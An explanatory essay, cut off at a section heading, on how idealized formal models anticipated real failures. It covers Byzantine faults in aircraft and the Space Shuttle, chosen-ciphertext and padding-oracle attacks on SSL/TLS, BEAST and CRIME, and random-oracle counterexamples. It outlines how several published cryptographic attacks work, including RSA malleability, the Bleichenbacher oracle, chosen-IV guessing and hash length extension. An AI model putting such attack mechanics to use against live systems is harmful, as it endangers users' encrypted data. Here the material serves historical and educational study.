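# When idealized formal models have correctly anticipated failures in real engineered systems

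## What it takes for a model to anticipate a failure

A formal model is a mathematical description of a system from which people prove or compute results. Engineers and theorists use such models to reason about things that are too expensive or dangerous to learn about by trial, such as aircraft control loops, auction rules, and the messages in an encryption protocol. Nearly every model contains idealizations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows are false of the real system but makes to keep the mathematics manageable. For example, a network model might assume that messages always arrive, and an auction model might assume that bidders never miscalculate.

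Some idealized models pointed to a failure years before anyone saw it in a working system. Others pointed to failures that never happened, or were used to prove the safety of systems that then failed. This mixed record matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model. That includes researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because the argument about risk in that field rests partly on formal models.

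Every result from a model has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows". A proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone has to examine the actual wires, bidders or programmers to find out whether the assumptions hold.

Comparing a model with later events has four possible outcomes. In an anticipated failure, someone derives the mechanism from a model and publishes it before the failure occurs, or before anyone finds it in a real system. In 1982, for example, three computer scientists described how a weak electrical signal could make redundant computers disagree, and in 2008 such a signal did so on a Space Shuttle. An explanation after the fact uses a model to account for a failure that people already knew about. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022), for example, traces a 2020 landing incident to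 a problem that computer scientists had described decades earlier. A false alarm is a failure that a model predicts or allows but that nobody sees in practice. For instance, one theorem shows that a single badly timed crash can keep a group of computers from ever agreeing if messages may take arbitrarily long, but engineers use time-outs, and the endless stall has remained mostly theoretical. A false assurance is a proof of safety or correctness for a system that then fails in a way people thought the proof ruled out. One data bus for vehicles had a formally verified method of keeping its clocks in step, but timing errors still split the network in a radiation test.

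A failure counts as anticipated only if it meets four conditions. The prediction must have been published before the failure happened. It must name a mechanism, since a general warning that something may go wrong will always come true eventually. The failure must have happened in a real system. There must also be evidence that the named mechanism caused the failure, rather than something resembling it.

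A model can anticipate a failure that has not yet happened or a flaw that exists but has not been found. A theorist's description of a weakness in a protocol already in use therefore counts, provided it came before the weakness was otherwise discovered. In such cases, it is fair to ask whether the theorist worked from the model or had already looked inside the system.

### Three computers and one bad sender

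Aircraft and spacecraft carry several computers that calculate the same thing and vote, so that the healthy ones can overrule a broken one. The vote works only if the healthy computers start from the same inputs, and a broken sensor can give them different values. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) worked out how many units a system needs to be safe from this, and showed that a system of three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that engineers had generally assumed three were enough.

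*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call faults of this sort Byzantine.

Take a sender S, say a sensor, and two receivers, A and B. S sends each receiver a 1 or a 0, and then A and B compare notes. Healthy receivers must end up using the same value, and if S is healthy, that value must be the one S sent. At most one of the three units is faulty, nobody knows which, and the faulty one may send anything. Three situations are enough to defeat any procedure:

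| Faulty unit | S sends to A | B tells A that S sent | S sends to B | A tells B that S sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 (false) | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (false) |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a healthy S sends 1, A must use 1 even when a faulty B reports that S sent 0. Likewise, if a healthy S sends 0, B must use 0 even when a faulty A reports that S sent 1. Now suppose S is the faulty unit and sends 1 to A and 0 to B, and each receiver correctly reports what it received. A has the same messages as in the first case, so it uses 1. B has the same messages as in the second, so it uses 0, and the two healthy receivers disagree. Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty unit can keep its false account consistent; the 1980 proof allows for infinitely many rounds. Relaxing the requirement does not help either, since getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of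 one another takes as many loyal generals as getting them to agree exactly.

Tolerating f faults requires at least 3f + 1 units, so one fault requires four units and two faults require seven. This follows from the three-unit case. If a procedure could handle f faults among 3f units, three computers could use it by each simulating f of those units. One faulty computer would then corrupt at most f units, so the three computers could reach the agreement that the table shows is impossible.

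A fourth unit solves the problem. S sends its value to three receivers, each receiver passes on what it got to the others, and each takes the majority. If S is faulty, all three receivers hold the same three values and make the same choice. If one receiver is faulty, each healthy receiver has two true copies against one false one.

Pease and his co-authors stated that the impossibility holds only if a faulty unit can pass on altered versions of what it received. If every value carries a code that only its originator can produce, healthy units can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty. The 1982 procedure without such codes also assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The 1982 paper examines how hardware could meet each assumption. Detecting a missing message, for example, requires a known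 maximum delay and clocks that agree to within a fixed error.

All of these idealizations make the modeled machine better than a real one. An impossibility result that holds even with perfect lines therefore still holds when the lines are bad, but a guarantee that relies on perfect lines may fail with real ones.

### The result against real hardware

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) argued that Byzantine faults, which theorists had modelled as traitorous generals, occur in real systems. For years designers could treat them as a theorist's invention. The paper gave engineers a working definition, any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, and described a series of incidents on a major fly-by-wire airliner that almost led to the type being grounded.

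"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) warns that processors reading their input from the same wire may still get different values, because a faulty input unit could put a "marginal signal" on the wire that some would read as 0 and others as 1. The best-documented case occurred on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for Shuttle mission STS-124, when one of the four main computers fell out of agreement with the other three. A second followed three seconds later, and the remaining two split during troubleshooting. None of the four was broken. According to an account by Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll, hosted by NASA, a diode had cracked in a unit that sent data to all four computers, and the crack turned the diode into a capacitor. Some bits on the data bus came out too small, and whether a computer could read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver.

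The Shuttle case passes all four tests. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" was published 26 years before the event and describes the mechanism down to the electrical detail, the computers did split, and there are photographs of the crack and traces of the distorted signals. The Shuttle's four computers were enough to satisfy the paper's famous bound, but the designers had got the fault-handling algorithms wrong. Decades before the 2008 failure, a technician in a laboratory had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a bus, and the resulting standing wave split the four computers two against two. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" therefore anticipated a mechanism, but nobody had forecast that this vehicle would fail in this way, although at least some people had already seen it happen in the laboratory.

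The radiation test gave a more mixed result, confirming that Byzantine faults occur in real hardware but also showing that the proof covered too little of the system. Researchers fired heavy ions at a controller chip for TTP/C, a data bus designed for cars and later used in aerospace. Over many thousands of runs, they recorded several system failures from Byzantine faults. Typically the damaged chip transmitted slightly too early or too late. If it was early, chips with fast clocks accepted the message and chips with slow clocks rejected it, and the bus's membership service then stopped the two groups from communicating. The verified clock-synchronization algorithm would have tolerated the timing error, but it depended on the membership service, which was where the system failed. Because the researchers deliberately provoked faults, their results can't be used to estimate how often such faults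 arise in service.

The landing that Daniels wrote about is harder to classify. All three primary flight computers of a China Airlines A330 shut down as it touched down at Taipei on 14 June 2020. The spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes stopped working too, and the crew braked manually, stopping the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network (ASN), each computer has two channels that check each other. The channels had drifted too far out of step, and when the pilot used the pedals, they produced rudder orders that differed by more than the monitor allowed. The first computer shut down, and control passed to the second and then the third, which were in the same condition.

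Those findings do not mention Byzantine generals. Daniels made the connection afterwards, as did Driscoll (2021) in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. No unit was broken in the sense of the three-unit proof, but *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) had noted that processors can get different values from a healthy input if they read it while it is changing, which is close to what happened. It is probably safer to classify the case as an explanation after the fact. An A320 whose thrust reverser stayed deployed during an aborted landing is an even weaker candidate, because Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, writes only that it "appears to be a variant" of the problem.

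A 2020 outage at Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, does not count as a success for the decades-old theory of Byzantine faults, because a network switch dropped messages and no machine sent conflicting ones. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes how the switch partially failed for six minutes on 2 November. One of three coordinating machines lost contact with the leader, while the third could still reach both. The cut-off machine kept calling elections and voting for itself, the third kept voting for the old leader, and the deadlock blocked all writes. Knock-on effects in the databases disrupted the company's control interfaces for six hours and 33 minutes. After other specialists objected to the term "Byzantine", Lianza and Snook added a postscript conceding that "omission fault" was the better name and that systems can tolerate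 such faults without Byzantine protocols. The paper's title still contains "Byzantine", so a list of successes compiled from titles would wrongly include this case.

Lianza and Snook also defend leaving Byzantine protection out of most such systems, arguing that a simple protocol with a known rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement or debug. Performance had long been an obstacle too. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) judged that earlier algorithms either assumed a synchronous system or were too slow to use.

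### The cases that nobody wrote down

These examples come from a record that omits many failures. Driscoll points out in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that safety-critical systems usually have to meet a failure limit somewhere between one in ten million and one in a billion per hour, while a mid-career designer has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. A designer who calls a failure impossible is judging from that limited experience. Repair staff see more failures but hardly ever write papers. Companies do not like to admit to failures, and a report of a single odd fault is only a page or two long, with no obvious journal to publish it. Driscoll thinks the biggest reason for the gaps is that most potential authors consider a once-in-a-lifetime fault not worth reporting. Some published reports also misidentify the failure. Hall found one that described an earlier in-service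 Byzantine failure among the same A330 components without recognising it as Byzantine.

Failures of that kind that are missing from the record would add to the theory's successes, but other missing failures would count against the models. Driscoll describes a redundant military system with three trays of electronics in one enclosure, in which a capacitor exploded and sent shards of plastic through the other two trays. A model that assumes the trays fail independently would not predict this. Driscoll maintains a public collection, NASA's *Real System Failures* (2012), and asks engineers to send in more examples.

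The record of formal models predicting failures looks better than it is, mainly because people forget the false alarms. Few people write a retrospective about a theorem when the failure it predicted never happened. The Byzantine generals problem was easier to remember because of its name. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport says the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem that name. Even so, the warning spread unevenly. A former Boeing employee told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft builders had known of the work since 1986, but that its military and space-station engineers still did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

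A list of famous successes can show that models sometimes anticipate failures, but estimating the chance that the next warning will prove right requires counting all past warnings, including the forgotten ones.

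## Security definitions that assumed stronger attackers than designers did

The Byzantine generals model let a faulty computer send anything, a harsher assumption than most designers thought necessary. Cryptographers make similarly harsh assumptions about attackers. They judge an encryption scheme against a security definition, a precise statement of what an attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. From about 1990, some of these definitions gave the attacker a power that many practitioners thought unrealistic, but in 1998 a researcher found that ordinary web servers gave attackers a weak form of it. A milder definition, in which the attacker can only choose some of the text to be encrypted, exposed a second flaw in 1995, which browsers still had in 2011.

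### Encryption as a game

Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, traces this way of working to a 1982 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who were then graduate students. A definition takes the form of a game between an attacker and a challenger. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt. The game for such a scheme runs like this:

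1. The challenger generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages, and hands over the result, called the challenge ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

Blind guessing wins half the time, and a scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. The standard is demanding because an attacker who can tell "buy" from "sell" has won without recovering a key. To prove that a scheme meets it, cryptographers show that anyone who could do noticeably better than chance could also solve a simpler problem that they believe is hard.

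Security definitions differ in how much help the attacker gets. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can obtain encryptions of any messages it likes, which is unavoidable when the key is public. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it also has a device that decrypts whatever it submits. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung formalized a version, nicknamed the lunchtime attack, in which the attacker loses the device before it receives the challenge, the ciphertext it must try to break. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker keep the device, provided it never submits the challenge itself. The same year, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor added a different security goal, non-malleability, which requires that an attacker be unable to turn one ciphertext into another with related contents.

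Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1999) showed in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* that a scheme that withstands the Rackoff–Simon attacker is also non-malleable and meets every weaker definition they considered. They also constructed schemes that meet a weaker definition but provably fail a stronger one. A proof of security against chosen-plaintext attack therefore doesn't establish security against an attacker who can get ciphertexts decrypted.

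### Why anyone wanted protection against a decryption device

Bellare and his co-authors conceded that chosen-ciphertext attacks seem "rather artificial" if taken too literally, because an attacker with a decryption device would surely use it on the one message they care about. They answered that a very similar situation arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a session key, and that a scheme meeting the strong definition is safer to build larger protocols from.

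Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, argued that engineers design protocols as if a ciphertext were a sealed envelope that only the addressee can open. But a ciphertext is a string of bits, so anyone can alter it or send a made-up one, and the receiver will try to decrypt it and react in some way.

The original form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, shows how much damage this can do. The public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and the ciphertext of a message m is

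c = mᵉ mod n.

Suppose a sealed bid m, a multiple of 10, is encrypted as c. A rival who multiplies c by (9/10)ᵉ mod n gets a valid encryption of 0.9m, and underbids by 10% without learning the bid. The same kind of multiplication gets around the rule against submitting the challenge ciphertext. The attacker picks a number x and submits c·xᵉ mod n, which looks like an unrelated ciphertext. The device returns mx mod n, and the attacker divides by x mod n to recover m.

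According to Shoup, people justified not taking the problem seriously by saying that meaningful chosen-ciphertext attacks were too hard to carry out and that protection, especially provable protection, was too inefficient. The second reason was partly justified in 1991. Dolev, Dwork and Naor had a scheme that met the strongest definition, but Shoup describes the one he published with Ronald Cramer in 1998 as the first practical system with a mathematical guarantee. A more efficient method called OAEP had been available since 1994, though its security argument relied on an idealized hash function.

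Theorists were not especially eager to persuade anyone, either. Rogaway recalls that cryptographers at MIT in the 1980s put "philosophy and beauty" ahead of usefulness. When he and Mihir Bellare later applied the theory to the practical problem of exchanging session keys, theorists found the problem uninteresting, and practitioners had no interest in the definitions and proofs.

### One bit from an error message

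SSL 3.0, which protected web traffic in the late 1990s, used RSA with a format called PKCS #1. The browser placed its secret in a block that began with two fixed bytes, 0 and 2, followed by random padding, and then encrypted the block. The server decrypted the block, checked its format, and if the format was wrong, sent an alert and closed the connection.

In 1998 Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, showed that this alert was enough to decrypt a recorded message. The attacker uses the multiplication trick, sending the server c·sᵉ mod n for various numbers s. The server never reveals the product ms, but if it accepts the format, the attacker knows that the product begins with 0 and 2. In other words,

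2B ≤ ms mod n < 3B,

where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes. Each acceptance rules out part of the range in which m could lie. By choosing later values of s in the light of earlier answers, the attacker shrinks the range to a single number. The attacker can't complete the connection, since that requires knowing the secret, but the server has leaked the useful bit by then.

Bleichenbacher estimated that an attack on a 1024-bit key would take roughly 2²⁰ submissions, about a million. His experiments suggested between 300,000 and two million, which Shoup considered a large number but still quite feasible.

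According to the paper, weakness to chosen-ciphertext attack "often is considered to be only a theoretical weakness" because theorists had assumed a device that returns the complete decryption. The attack needed only the one bit that the server returned per query.

The definitions were published seven or eight years before the attack, which exploited a flaw in a protocol that people were using, but they anticipated its mechanism only in general terms. They identified a class of schemes that are unsafe if an attacker can learn about the decryption of ciphertexts it made up. They included nothing about error messages or PKCS #1, and no estimate of how many queries an attack would take. Someone who had tested PKCS #1 against the definition in 1991 could have found that it failed, but would still have needed to notice that servers were revealing information about how the attacker's ciphertexts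 decrypted.

A separate line of theory came closer to anticipating Bleichenbacher's attack. He cites an established result that any algorithm that can predict the last bit of an RSA message from its ciphertext can be used to decrypt the whole message. Theorists had found this reassuring because it meant that the last bit was as well hidden as the rest of the message. It also implies that a server that leaks one bit may leak everything. Johan Håstad and Mats Näslund had recently extended the result to every individual bit. Bleichenbacher could in principle have used their algorithm, but he designed his own to keep the number of queries down.

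Nobody had proved PKCS #1 secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, so this was not a case of a proof giving false assurance. Shoup noted that small changes to SSL would stop this particular attack, but that designers would add them only if they already suspected the encryption scheme.

### The same bit by other routes

Bleichenbacher's paper already described a second way to get the answer, which is to time the server's replies instead of relying on its error messages. A server that checks the format first and verifies a signature only when the format is right takes longer to reject a well-formatted message. The designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old format and told servers to treat good and bad blocks alike, so every server had to hide every observable difference, including timing.

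Many implementations remained vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack long after he published it. In the talk *Real World Crypto 2013*, Langley (2013), an engineer who worked on Google's web encryption, listed the attack among the problems that had troubled secure websites in recent years. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young published ROBOT, short for "Return of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". They found the weakness on 27 of the hundred most visited domains and used it to sign a message with Facebook's private key. In 2023, 25 years after the original paper, Hubert Kario's Marvin attack recovered the same information from small timing differences in several widely used libraries.

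Symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one key, had a similar problem. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that receivers often reveal whether the padding at the end of a decrypted message is valid, and that an attacker can use this to recover the text. *Authenticated Encryption in TLS* (Paterson, 2013) describes the later attacks and the attempted fix. A timing difference of about two milliseconds was enough to recover Outlook passwords sent over TLS in around three hours. The TLS 1.2 standard then instructed programmers to equalize the processing time. Its recommended method left a small timing difference, which the standard noted but described as not believed to be large enough to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in the Lucky 13 attack, using a difference of around one microsecond.

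Langley attributes such failures to the fact that code whose running time does not depend on secrets is unusual and hard to test. Programmers were fixing one leak at a time, while a scheme that meets the strong definition stays safe even if the attacker sees the full decryption of every other ciphertext. The definition was therefore more useful for choosing a scheme than for predicting any particular attack, because people who adopted a conforming scheme did not need to guess where the next leak would appear.

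### Predictable starting values

The second case involves a weaker attacker and a more exact warning. Cipher block chaining, or CBC, is a way of encrypting a long message with a cipher E that handles only one short block at a time. The sender combines each block of text Pᵢ with the previous block of ciphertext, using the bitwise operation XOR (written ⊕), and encrypts the result:

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁).

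In CBC encryption, the first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting value called the initialization vector. Cryptographers have proved CBC secure against chosen-plaintext attack if this value is fresh and random for every message. Many protocols saved effort by starting each message with the last ciphertext block of the previous one, which any eavesdropper could already see.

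Suppose the attacker suspects that an earlier block Pᵢ was x, and can see the value Cⱼ₋₁ that the sender will use next. It gets the sender to encrypt x ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁. The two copies of Cⱼ₋₁ cancel, leaving

Cⱼ = E(x ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁),

which equals Cᵢ exactly when the guess was right. An attacker who can confirm guesses wins the game described above every time.

Phillip Rogaway (1995) pointed out the problem in *Problems with Proposed IP Cryptography*, an Internet draft posted on 19 June 1995 that commented on plans for encrypting Internet traffic at the packet level. Two months later, Karn, Metzger and Simpson (1995) accepted a simple counter as a starting value in *ESP DES-CBC*, a standard for the same kind of traffic. In a July 1997 draft, Madson and Doraswamy (1997) recommended random values but also described chaining from the previous message as common practice, and considered it an advantage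 that chaining revealed less about the random number generator. TLS 1.0, released in 1999, used chained starting values.

On 6 February 2002, Dai's *an attack against SSH2 protocol* (2002) applied Rogaway's observation to SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Dai explained that the attack would be awkward there because each SSH packet begins with a length field that the attacker can't freely choose, so the attacker might have to wait some 65,000 packets for a chance. The first reactions were cool. Kirch (2002), in *Re: ssh*, followed the mathematics but couldn't "quite see a practical attack", and Bill Sommerfeld called it "extremely narrow". Dai's reply, *Re: an attack against SSH2 protocol* (2002), corrected a misunderstanding about which blocks were exposed and added that TLS might have the same weakness. By 13 February the discussion had reached the TLS mailing list,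 where the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, quoted in a further message, *Re: an attack against SSH2 protocol* (2002), advised that future versions of TLS should use unpredictable values.

By Gregory Bard's account, he and Bodo Möller each worked out the attack on SSL later in 2002. Bard published a complicated version in 2004. His 2006 paper, *A Challenging but Feasible Blockwise-Adaptive Chosen-Plaintext Attack on SSL*, described a simpler one, in which a victim whose traffic all passes through one encrypted tunnel opens a malicious Java applet that supplies the chosen text. SSL encrypts no header ahead of the data, so the obstacle Dai had met in SSH did not apply. The attack could identify a secret, such as a stock or a PIN, from a list of up to about a thousand options. Bard wrote that the paper's main purpose was to disprove the "myth" that such attacks were of theoretical interest only.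 TLS 1.1, finished in April 2006, fixed the flaw.

Five years later most browsers and servers were still using TLS 1.0. On 23 September 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated BEAST, an attack on browsers, at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Register (2011) had reported that they planned to decrypt a PayPal login cookie. Their paper, *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas* (Duong and Rizzo, 2011), added one important idea to Bard's. An attacker who controls the length of the text in front of the secret can make a block contain only one unknown byte. The attacker can find that byte in at most 256 guesses and then move on to the next, so the secret no longer has to come from a short list. Duong and Rizzo had worked out most of the rest independently and were surprised to find Bard's papers.

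### Sixteen years of not acting

Duong and Rizzo thought the world had ignored the earlier papers because none included a working exploit against real software. Comments from the time support this. In 2007 a contributor signed Jerry, in *More info in my AES128-CBC question*, called the attack "a clever bit of math" that was worth knowing about when designing protocols, but not a worry "except in very unusual circumstances". In ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), published on the day of the demonstration, Langley wrote that people had believed the attacks to be largely theoretical.

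Even people who took the warning seriously had trouble acting on it. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a workaround from 2002 that sent an empty message before each real one to randomize the starting value. The protocol allowed this, but some programs took the empty message to mean that the connection had ended, so few people turned the workaround on. Google tried it again in Chrome after hearing from Duong and Rizzo in 2011 but had to remove it. Common libraries had not implemented TLS 1.1, which would not have been a complete fix anyway because an attacker could force a browser back to SSL 3.0. Duong told The Register that every fix proposed since May had been incompatible with some existing application. Browser makers finally solved the problem by sending one byte of each message separately from the rest. According to Langley, they deployed the change together even though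 it broke some sites, including Tokyo Disneyland's ticketing system.

Another remedy was to switch to RC4, a cipher that does not use chaining. Many experts recommended it, and Google's servers already preferred it. By 2013 Paterson and colleagues had shown that statistical biases in RC4 let an attacker recover text sent repeatedly over TLS.

The sceptics also had a reasonable argument about priorities. Langley pointed out in 2011 that the BEAST attacker needs a fast connection between the victim and the website, and that anyone in that position had easier options, such as quietly keeping the victim on an unencrypted version of the site. BEAST was a demonstration by researchers, so it is evidence that the flaw was exploitable, not that criminals were using it. But the sceptics were wrong to assume that the circumstances the attack required would stay unusual. Choosing part of the text that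 someone else encrypts is hard in a remote login session, but it can be routine in a browser, because a page from one site can make the browser send requests to another with the user's cookies attached.

### How exact the warnings were

Rogaway's warning meets the tests for an anticipated failure better than the chosen-ciphertext definitions do. Rogaway identified the exact fault that BEAST exploited 16 years later. He was reviewing a concrete design, but it was for packet encryption, and others had to apply the result to SSH and TLS. The proof for CBC also required random starting values, which TLS 1.0 did not supply, so anyone comparing the two could have seen the gap.

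The definitions also missed some attacks. In the usual game, the attacker submits a whole message and gets a whole ciphertext back. *Blockwise-Adaptive Attackers* (Joux, Martinet and Valette, 2002) showed that several encryption methods with security proofs, including CBC, become insecure when software encrypts a message piece by piece and the attacker can see one piece before choosing the next. Duong and Rizzo later proposed a version of the game in which the attacker can also shift the block boundaries. They had already found the attack this change describes, so their version counts as an explanation after the fact.

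Compression exposed a larger omission in the standard game, which requires the attacker to pick two messages of equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. If software compresses a message before encrypting it, text that repeats part of a secret compresses better and produces a shorter ciphertext, so the length reveals something about the content. John Kelsey described this leak in 2002, and in 2012 Duong and Rizzo used it to recover cookies in an attack called CRIME. The delay was roughly a decade, as it had been for Bard and Möller, but the standard definition did not cover this leak because it excluded differences in length. Langley says that the engineers who designed SPDY, a faster replacement for the web's basic protocol, were smart networking people who chose an ordinary compression method because Kelsey's result was not widely known. He thinks a public demonstration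 in 2002 might have changed that.

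## The random-oracle assumption

The security definitions in the last section allow for a powerful attacker, but many of the proofs that use them make optimistic assumptions about the hash function. A hash function is a short public program that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, called a digest. A good digest is quick to compute and looks random. It should be practically impossible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs with the same digest.

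By the early 1990s designers were using hash functions in ways that these properties alone could not justify. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) proposed analysing such designs as if the hash function were a random oracle, an imaginary box that anyone can query, including the attacker. The box picks a random answer for each new string and gives the same answer whenever that string is submitted again. There is no program to read, because the only complete description of such a function would be an impossibly large table. The designer proves a protocol secure with the box, then replaces the box with a real hash function.

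The random-oracle assumption made provable security practical. With it, Bellare and Rogaway could prove security against the Rackoff–Simon attacker for a scheme that needs only one RSA-type operation to encrypt a message and one to decrypt it. They acknowledged that replacing the oracle with a real hash function was "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience".

A proof in this model rules out attacks that use the hash function only by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs, provided the underlying problem is hard. It does not cover attacks that exploit the hash function's code. Bellare and Rogaway therefore required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function that would replace the oracle, but they did not formally define independence.

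### Length extension and Flickr

MD5, a standard hash function at the time, cuts a message into blocks and processes them in order, updating a running value that becomes the digest after the last block. Someone who knows a message's digest and length can therefore resume the computation and get the digest of a longer message, without knowing the original text. A random oracle's output for the longer message would be independent of its output for the shorter one.

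The difference matters when a website uses a hash to check who sent a request. Suppose the site and an outside application share a secret key, and the application signs each request with the digest of the key followed by the request. This would be safe if the hash were a random oracle, because nobody without the key could work out the digest for a new request. With MD5, anyone who sees one signed request can append data to it and compute a valid signature for the longer request. Bellare and Rogaway gave this example in 1993, crediting an earlier observation, and suggested remedies such as discarding part of the digest or limiting the length of the input.

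Sixteen years later, Duong and Rizzo reported in *Flickr's API Signature Forgery Vulnerability* (2009) that Flickr, a site with more than 3.6 billion photos, had this flaw. An attacker could send valid requests in the name of any application that used Flickr's programming interface. An attacker who also exploited other weaknesses could get into the accounts of people who had authorized such an application. They listed ten other sites whose documentation described the same signing process, but had not tested them. One, Remember The Milk, reported that it was not vulnerable. Vimeo tried to fix the problem by requiring a particular parameter to come first, but an attacker could still add data at the end.

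A published warning had anticipated this failure exactly, but it was based on how MD5 works. Anyone who had analysed Flickr's method in the random-oracle model alone would have found it safe.

### A scheme that no hash function can rescue

Flickr only needed a better way of hashing, but some schemes can't be fixed that way. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) proves that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

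Bellare and Rogaway had already warned that a designer could contrive a protocol to fail with one known hash function. For example, a program might reveal its secret whenever the oracle's answer to a message matches the message's MD5 digest. Switching to another hash function would prevent this failure.

The 1998 construction defeats every hash function at once. It starts from a secure signature scheme and adds a trapdoor. Before signing a message m, the signer treats m as the description of a program and checks whether

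O(m) = Pₘ(m),

where O(m) is the oracle's answer and Pₘ(m) is what the program outputs when it receives its own description as input. If the two match, the signer hands over the secret key. A random oracle's answer is unrelated to any program, so an attacker has practically no chance of finding a match. Once a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can ask for a signature on that function's own code. Both sides of the equation are then the same computation, and they always match.

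A signer who had to run any program an attacker sent might wait a very long time. Canetti and his co-authors avoided this by having the attacker attach a short proof that the match holds. The signer can check this proof, of a type Silvio Micali had devised, quickly. The argument also works only if the function's description is short enough to use as input. They left open whether some real function could pass their test if its inputs and outputs together were shorter than its description.

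Nobody would build such a signature scheme, and the paper itself calls its examples "unnatural". It makes no claim about schemes that people had proposed, but it refuted the common belief that a random-oracle proof rules out structural flaws in a scheme, which would mean that any successful attack must exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

The three disagreed about what followed, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Canetti called the random-oracle model a bad abstraction. He contrasted it with the idealization of networked computers as simple machines that each run one algorithm, because he thought a protocol secure in that model at least has some secure implementation. He added that random-oracle proofs lose one of the main benefits of provable security, because someone might break every implementation of a scheme without solving the hard problem its proof depends on.

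Goldreich argued that a random-oracle proof is no evidence that an implementation is secure, but accepted that the model could be a sanity check for ruling out bad designs. Goldreich still advised leaving such proofs out of papers for the time being, because readers misunderstood them.

Halevi would "much rather" see standards built around schemes with random-oracle proofs than around schemes without them. It bothered Halevi that theory could not explain why the model worked so well in practice. One possibility was that the success was illusory and attacks would turn up later, although this would become less likely the longer none appeared. Halevi asked for "less artificial" examples of failure.

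### The Fiat–Shamir transform

The next counterexamples concerned a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a homework analogy. A student locks 100 answers in separate boxes, and the professor picks ten at random to grade. If those are right, most of the others probably are too. But people who don't trust the professor can't tell whether the choice was random.

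The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the professor with a hash function. The student publishes a commitment, a set of digests that fixes the answers without revealing them, and hashes it to determine which boxes to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the student can prove the same thing to any number of strangers without answering each one's questions.

A cheating prover can change the commitment and hash again, hoping for an easier challenge. In Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, the cryptographer Matthew Green calculates that if only one of 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges would let the prover cheat, 2⁵⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁶. His calculation treats the hash function as a random oracle. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern used the same model in 1996 to prove that signature schemes made with the transform are secure.

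In 2001 Boaz Barak constructed an interactive protocol that is sound, meaning that a cheat almost never succeeds. The transform makes it unsound, whichever hash function is used. Two years later, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, Goldwasser and Kalai built on Barak's technique to show that some secure three-message identification schemes become insecure signature schemes with any real hash function. Fiat and Shamir had designed the transform for this type of scheme.

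These protocols were also designed to fail. Canetti told Quanta that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way". Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who criticized security proofs on other grounds, argued that a proof's need for a random oracle did not indicate a real weakness. For 27 years after the 1998 theorem, defenders of the transform could dismiss the counterexamples as contrived.

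### False proofs in a standard system

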